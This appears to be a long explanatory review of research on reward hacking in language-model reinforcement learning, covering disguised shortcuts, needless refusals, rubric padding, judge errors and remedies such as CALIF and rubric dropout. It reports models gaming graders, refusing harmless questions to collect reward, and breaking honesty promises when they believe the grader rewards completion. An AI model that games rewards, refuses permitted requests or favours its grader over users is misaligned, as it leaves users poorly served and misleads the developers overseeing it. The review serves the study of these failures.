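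Some answers were plain lists. Others looked like general rules but named one particular car after another. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may reward hiding a shortcut as well as using one. However, the checking program accepted both forms, so it did not favor the disguised one. The instruction to write a rule may explain the disguise just as well.

The comparison between model families doesn't prove that RLVR caused the shortcuts, since those models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues provided better evidence by training two copies of the same model and changing only the checking program. With the ordinary check, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles began to diverge midway through training, and the gap kept growing. When the reward came from renamed puzzles, the gap stayed close to zero.

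The same idea could work for customer-service training. A developer could run each scenario with different customer names, order numbers and prices, so that an agent couldn't earn the reward by memorizing details of a fixed database. Changing these details would not catch an agent that skips a confirmation step or makes a false statement but still reaches the right final state, because those shortcuts don't depend on the details.

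A stricter rule can also reject correct answers. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based checks often do this, though they seldom accept a wrong answer. Replacing them with a model-based check improved training results by an average of 2.3 points in some cases, but other model-based checks were easy to exploit.

### Refusing to answer

Refusing is another easy way to satisfy a poorly designed reward, since a refusal needs no information about the request. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with single questions about images. The model should answer the harmless questions and refuse the risky ones.

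The simplest reward is called "outcome-only". Unlike the outcome rewards of customer-service training, it scores only the structure of the response, in a way that strongly favors refusal, and doesn't compare the response with a correct answer. A second version also looks for keywords from a reference answer, and a third adds keywords for objects in the image, to encourage the model to use visual evidence. The table gives the share of responses that a much larger model classified as reward hacking, which includes invented visual evidence and stock phrases as well as needless refusals.

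| Reward | 2 billion parameters, clear questions | 2 billion parameters, ambiguous questions | 32 billion parameters, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 48.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 30.6% | 11.9% |
| With answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% | – |

Comparing responses with a reference answer helped a great deal. Adding the image keywords made the results worse, probably because a policy can mention an object without checking the image for it. In a separate experiment on charts, hacking decreased when a vision-language model judged the visual evidence instead.

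The larger model hacked the simplest reward less often, but its responses were still worse than those of the model before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. Refusals were also more common for ambiguous questions, where an assistant most needs to judge whether to answer.

Yao, Wang and colleagues argue that training created new failures as well as preserving old ones. The share of hacking was even higher when counting only responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's response to the same question. This fits their conclusion, though the measure doesn't exclude questions on which the earlier model had already hacked. The fall in average quality is more direct evidence. With the simplest reward, the smallest model's average fell by almost one point on a ten-point scale.

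Yao, Wang and colleagues also ran an extreme test, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. Across model sizes, the hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. They think GRPO's normalization reduces the effect of the extreme reward. If one rollout in a group of eight uses the phrase, its advantage is 5 − (−1) = 6 with RLOO but still only 2.65 with GRPO. The smaller advantage slows the spread of the phrase but doesn't change which response the reward favors.

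A service agent can face the same temptation without any component designed to favor refusal, as in the invented refund example. (Policies can also exploit written rubrics, and an easy component can crowd out the main task even when nobody intended to reward a shortcut.)

### Whether the habits spread

A habit can spread to text that the reward doesn't score. In Baldo and colleagues' story-writing run, the reward model received only the finished story, not the reasoning before it. Yet the share of reasoning passages naming the Reddit forum that the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. This can happen because training applies the same advantage to the reasoning as to the rest of the rollout. Training may therefore also change the reasoning that developers read to find out what a model is doing. Such patterns were less common with Dynalize.

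More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may behave worse on others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites, among other evidence, a November 2025 Anthropic study in which training on overt reward hacking made models more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those in their training. The models in that study cheated on programming tasks, not in dialogue. Changing the training instructions to permit the behavior the reward encourages is a partial remedy, but Højmark and colleagues note that it can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

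Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking, a more general tendency than any particular reward hack. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the behavior the developer intended, a reward-seeking model acts identically to one that aims to do what the developer intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

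Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing the model's beliefs. They train one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They train a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences. They then give both copies a programming task that can be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The difference in the copies' behavior shows how much the grader's supposed preference matters.

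They applied this test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents. Its responses after reading them showed that breaking the promise depended largely on what the model believed its grader wanted. On 14 programming evaluations, the model also sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training progressed, while its choices between other authorities changed little.

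Training on reward hacking made behavior depend even more on beliefs about the grader. Changing those beliefs shifted behavior by 33 percentage points on average in an open model with about 120 billion parameters, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. This supports the idea that learning specific hacks can make a model attend to its grader more generally, at least in programming.

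The effect doesn't appear in every model trained with RLVR. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post about a course project, reports a failed attempt to replicate it in Olmo 3. Yet Helff and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models use shortcuts in logic puzzles. Together, these results suggest that a model can exploit a faulty check without developing a general tendency to seek whatever its grader rewards.

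*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while a trick that works in one is useless in the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it on different reinforcement learning pipelines.

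None of these experiments on reward-seeking trained a model on dialogue. Højmark and colleagues expect the behavior to depend on context, so a model might reason about graders in programming tasks but simply try to please the user in ordinary chat. The closest evidence from dialogue comes from the training with validation-seeking users, where a readiness to agree carried over from simulated conversations to forum posts about real conflicts. Baldo and colleagues trained on only one task at a time and expect that combining several could produce more complex hacking that is harder to detect.

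## Conversations that no program can grade

Mathematics and code suit verifiable rewards because checking an answer is far easier than finding one. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it reaches a number, but a program can instantly compare that number with the answer key. Experts agree on the key, and later events can't change whether the answer was right.

Conversations about grief, a career or a sore knee usually lack all of these advantages. A good reply doesn't have to match any reference reply, and two sensible readers may rank the same replies differently. The result may also come long after the conversation ends, if anyone learns it at all. For example, it can take weeks to see whether advice about a knee worked.

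Some qualities of a reply are hard to check but not impossible. A doctor with enough time could settle most of the question of whether the knee advice is medically sound. Other qualities, such as tone, have no agreed standard. Readers may disagree about whether a condolence is warm or cloying, and asking more readers would measure the disagreement without resolving it. Better judges can therefore help much more with grading medical accuracy than with grading tone.

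*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how hard taste is to predict. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of Chinese creative texts with known human preferences. One model picked the better reply 94.3% of the time on a general benchmark but picked the preferred text in only 56.4% of these pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on 200,000 in-house comparisons reached 64.7%. The paper doesn't report how often two readers agreed, so some of the shortfall may come from the language or the training data rather than from differences in taste.

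### Turning preferences into multiple-choice questions

One way to create a checkable answer is to change the task. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, start with a prompt and two replies, one of which a preference dataset marks as better. The policy reads both in random order, reasons about them and names the better one. It earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches the dataset and 0 otherwise. The researchers hope that a policy that learns to recognize good replies will also write better ones.

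They trained three models on about 20,000 such questions and compared them with copies trained on a preference reward model's scores. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | Preference reward model | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
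| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 14 billion | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The last model, which does not reason before it answers, gained almost nothing over the reward-model run. The largest gain was 3.29 points on an average that mixes scores on different scales, and nearly half of that gain came from a single chat benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The preference data alone doesn't explain the gain. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained the first model on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, it reached only 33.8.

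However, a policy trained only on multiple-choice questions began to write very short replies. To prevent this, the researchers added a small set of ordinary prompts scored by a preference reward model, with a weight of 0.1. The method therefore still partly depends on the preference reward modeling it was meant to replace. Its answer key also records the opinion of whoever labeled the data, so the program verifies only that the policy agrees with that opinion.

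### The probability of a reference answer

Where a reference answer exists but a program can't recognize all its paraphrases, the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the program. In *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the policy reasons about a question and answers it. The method then removes that answer, puts the reference in its place and measures how probable the policy finds each token of the reference after its own reasoning. Good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. The reward is

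$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(z) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j(\varnothing),\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the reference, $p_j(z)$ is the probability of token $j$ after the reasoning $z$, and $p_j(\varnothing)$ is its probability with no reasoning. The subtraction keeps the policy from earning credit for answers that were easy to guess anyway. "Clip" limits the result to the range from 0 to 1.

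Averaging the token probabilities works better than multiplying them, because one unexpected synonym can make the whole product very small. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the geometric mean increases from 0.18 to 0.32, while the ordinary mean increases only from 0.54 to 0.55.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. Its average on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 with a rule-based reward. The difference between the two rewards was larger for a Llama model, which scored 42.3, compared with 38.5 with the rule-based reward.

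None of these benchmarks tests conversation, and the method would transfer badly to it. If the reference condolence opens with "I'm so sorry", reasoning that leads to a different but equally kind opening gets a lower reward. The reward also depends only on the reasoning, not on the answer the policy wrote. This does little harm on an exam question, because the answer normally follows from the reasoning. But a chat model could reason considerately and then reply curtly without lowering its reward.

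### Comparing pieces of writing

A judge can compare two attempts even without a reference answer. Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge that reads two pieces of writing, writes principles suited to the task, critiques both pieces and scores each from 0 to 10. Its training reward was verifiable in the same limited sense as the multiple-choice questions, because a program checked whether the judge gave the higher score to the piece people had preferred.

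To train the writer, the method picks one rollout from each group at random as a temporary reference. Every rollout that the judge scores above the reference gets an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1. A single draw gives only a crude comparison, but over many draws a rollout that beats more of the others gets +1 more often. If the reference is better or worse than nearly all the others, the method discards the group.

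| Training of Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | WritingBench | Company's writing test | Self-justification, share of reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | – |
| Preference reward model with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 | 22% |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 | 4% |

The model trained on the preference reward model had the highest WritingBench score of any model tested, even though its replies had often become gibberish. It also padded its replies with explanations of how well they met the request. The company's own test revealed the problem, but the scores on that test come from another reward model, fitted to human comparisons of replies to the same queries.

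People also compared versions of the model that had first learned from example texts. They preferred the version trained with the pairwise judge to its starting point in 47 of 166 cases, preferred the starting point in 13, and called the other 106 ties. When they compared it with the version trained with the preference reward model, they preferred the pairwise judge's version in 28 cases and the other in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

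The pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of creative pairs, compared with 64.7% for the preference reward model, but training with the judge produced better results. As in the counseling experiment, accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons was a poor guide to how well a reward would work in training. The two runs also used different algorithms, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from judging in pairs.

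### Checking the facts of a role

Role-play has no single right reply either, but a reply can contradict the character's history. *RAIDEN-R1* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy for mentioning the right fact. For example, if a user asks a character from Fujian which city he comes from, the reply must contain "Fuzhou". For facts with several names, a language model writes a short program that accepts the variants.

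Training with a keyword-based reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about earlier conversation from 80.3% to 88.7%, and on questions about the character's background from 86.6% to 88.0%. Its score for staying within the role's boundaries, which the reward didn't cover, fell from 62.8% to 51.4%. The model also learned to include irrelevant material such as code snippets, since a keyword counts wherever it appears. The developers then required more than 70% of the text to be Chinese characters. A keyword check would presumably also accept "I have never been to Fuzhou" if the keyword were "Fuzhou".

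*VeriRole* moves the check to a step before the reply. The policy first extracts the relevant cues from the context, and the reward builds on those cues. Suppose a user asks a ship's cook about his captain, and the character profile mentions that the captain once saved his life. A program can check whether the policy found that fact, but not whether the answer sounds like a ship's cook, and the reward leaves that to the policy. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose by 18.9% on the RAIDEN benchmark, which assigns each turn an explicit objective, but by only 4.55% on CharacterEval, another role-play benchmark. *Character-R1* (2026) tries to cover more of the reply by rewarding overlap with a reference, which brings back the problem that equally good replies can differ from the reference.

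### How a rubric becomes a score

Rubrics reach further than keywords because a judge can apply any criterion that somebody can put into words. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. Each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights, positive for things the reply should do and negative for things it shouldn't. The judge marks each criterion as true or false of the reply. The reward is

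$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. An invented rubric gives 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist and 2 for naming an alternative. Telling the user to stop the tablets has a weight of −4, and a reply that avoids this advice earns 4 points. A reply that also gives the warning and an alternative scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 ≈ 0.79. The reply "Hello" scores 4 / 14 ≈ 0.29 just for avoiding the dangerous advice.

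The sum has the same structure as the weighted rewards for customer service, and GRPO treats it the same way, but here each $g_k$ is a judge's opinion rather than a program's output.

### Criteria that the judge wrongly credits

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They did two training runs per subject, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same replies against the same criteria, so any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's must come from the judging rather than the rubric.

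Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
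| New credits that the panel rejects | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. By the end, most of the new credit the policy received was undeserved. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in the medical domain, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close and the share of undeserved credit did not grow.

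The panel is also made up of language models, but they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The weak-judge policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the strong-judge policy finished at 0.316.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in one sentence, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted these descriptions into types:

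- In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them, such as naming a drug's benefits when the criterion asked for benefits and risks.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the reply only implied.
- In 29%, the reply covered the right topic but not the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. A developer could reduce the largest group by splitting compound criteria before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues more generally for repairing defects in a rubric before the policy can exploit them.

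A panel of three expensive models is rarely affordable throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those replies become when the rubric is removed. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to write similar replies without the rubric. The gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the panel's score peaked.

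The same test shows how much of the task is guessing what the rubric contains. The panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt. The trained policies, which never saw the rubric, scored at least 0.45 below the level possible with it. Not seeing the rubric gives a policy an incentive to mention everything that might be on it.

### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

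That is roughly what happened, even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical replies from before and after training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's replies on 85.8% of prompts, but the same models without the rubric preferred the original policy's replies on 78.4%.

Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Replies were 2.8 times as long as before and contained more false claims. The judge correctly found that the replies met more of the criteria, but the criteria barely covered the ways in which they got worse.

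An analysis of 12,956 criteria suggests why. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% depended on the absence of a fault or on whether a claim was true. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be padded, misleading or subtly wrong.

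The strong-judge policy's HealthBench scores improved until the end of training, but they could not have revealed this problem. HealthBench is also a rubric, and 76% of its weight rewards responses for what they include.

In the comparison without a rubric, however, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long reply with several mistakes below a short accurate one. Different instructions might have produced a less lopsided result. No people compared the replies, and each setting had only one training run, but the result went in the same direction in all four runs. The strong judge reduced but did not eliminate the loss in overall quality, which fell from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

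### Planted biases and missing criteria

A judge may also favor features that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such preferences under controlled conditions in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They introduced the preferences themselves by adding 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the score with and without the bonus.

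Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On a second dataset, which covers instruction following, the policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a particular layout at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. The features it found early already tended to appear in good replies, so ordinary learning had been making them more common. The evidence for this pattern comes from only six runs, and in two other settings the policy never found the bonus.

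*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, to avoid giving the policy a fixed target. All rollouts for the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria. Criteria that repeat each other weaken the effect. If three near-copies each have a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so a variant groups similar criteria and removes them together.

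Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from a stronger judge rose to 67.5 on science questions and then fell by more than 20 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. With dropout removing half the criteria, the stronger judge's score peaked at 69.8 and then fell by 16.4 points. Over the last 200 of 600 steps, dropout raised the average score from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Dropout therefore slows the decline but can't supply criteria that nobody wrote, and a developer who could recognize the peak would gain more by stopping training there.

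### Training on checkable instructions

Some user requests are easy to verify, such as one for a reply under 100 words that mentions the warranty twice. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with up to six such constraints and rewarded them only for meeting the constraints. They also built IFBench, a benchmark of 58 kinds of constraint that the training did not include.

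| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and a preference reward model | 30 | 31.6 |

The skill carried over to new constraints, but general chat quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, dropped by more than a third. In one extreme case, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required a long answer containing certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold and gave no calculation.

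The remedy in the last row is a form of gating. If a reply satisfies any constraints, it gains 1 point when a preference reward model scores it above average and loses 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the chat quality but lost most of the improvement on IFBench. The run lasted 1,100 steps, while Pyatkin and colleagues typically trained for about 2,000, so more training might have recovered some of that improvement.

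Yoon, Seo and colleagues (*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2026) found the same trade-off in newer models. When they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, three judges rated its answer 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2, although IFBench gives that reply full marks. In all three pairs of released OLMo 3 models that they compared, the version trained with verifiable rewards satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it.

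Their own remedy, CALIF, uses neither a judge nor a preference reward model. It asks how natural a reply would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. Let $\ell$ be the average log probability per token that the model before training assigns to the reply in that case. Two replies from that earlier model set the limits. One, written with the constraints, gives $\ell_0$, and the other, written without them, gives $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the fraction of constraints satisfied and $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the reward is

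$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A string of keywords would be a very improbable answer to the flower shop's question, so it gets no bonus. The upper limit is there because repetitive text is highly predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher probability, the smallest model's replies grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, mostly repetition, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

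The next table averages five model settings, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Reply quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

The judge rated quality without regard to the constraints, so some loss may be unavoidable when a model obeys an awkward instruction. But on prompts where a model had failed the constraints before training and passed them afterward, quality fell by 2.05 points with the constraint reward and by only 0.28 with CALIF. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable, unless CALIF mainly learned the constraints that interfere least with quality. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. At the strength that fully preserved the smallest model's quality, the share of constraints it satisfied rose by less than one point.

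The size of CALIF's bonus hardly affected quality, which held up at every value from 0.001 to 1. This is probably because GRPO's normalization can cancel the bonus's size when all rollouts in a group satisfy the same number of constraints.

### Wider criteria or learned preferences

These results leave room for two views of what to do about open conversation. One is that developers can widen rubrics and rules until they cover most of what matters. The judges who found a decline in quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment used written definitions of conciseness, relevance and correctness, with a description of what earned a 1 or a 7. The training rubrics gave those qualities little weight, but developers could have written them in. If a fault is hard to foresee, developers can add a criterion once it appears, as researchers did with the penalties in the counseling experiment.

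The opposing view is that preference models remain necessary because people can recognize some qualities that they can't define. Pyatkin and colleagues' results fit this view, since a general preference model recovered chat quality that no constraint described. So does the creative-writing test, where the reward model trained on human choices predicted taste better than the judge that wrote out its principles first. However, the judge had learned from far fewer writing comparisons, and neither predicted taste very accurately. CALIF is also compatible with this view, because it preserves the quality of an existing model instead of teaching new qualities. One such model, Tulu 3, had already learned from preferences.

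The case for widening rubrics is strongest for qualities that are hard to check. Medical accuracy has a standard, and a better judge and a heavier weight on errors should both bring the reward closer to it. A rubric for warmth or style can only reflect its author's taste, so a developer who wants to please many different readers has to learn from their choices somehow. A preference model can do this, but it isn't safe to optimize for long, as the gibberish on WritingBench and the counselor's "Okay" both show. Pyatkin and colleagues used one for a bonus of fixed size that depends on passing a check, which at least limits how much a reply can gain by exploiting the model.

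A direct test would be to train the same policy twice, once on a rubric that gives substantial weight to errors and padding and once on the original rubric plus a preference model, and then have people compare the replies. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting the rubric and adding negative criteria as next steps but did not try either. Negative criteria could create new problems, much as Baldo and colleagues' fix to their counseling reward model led to curt replies.
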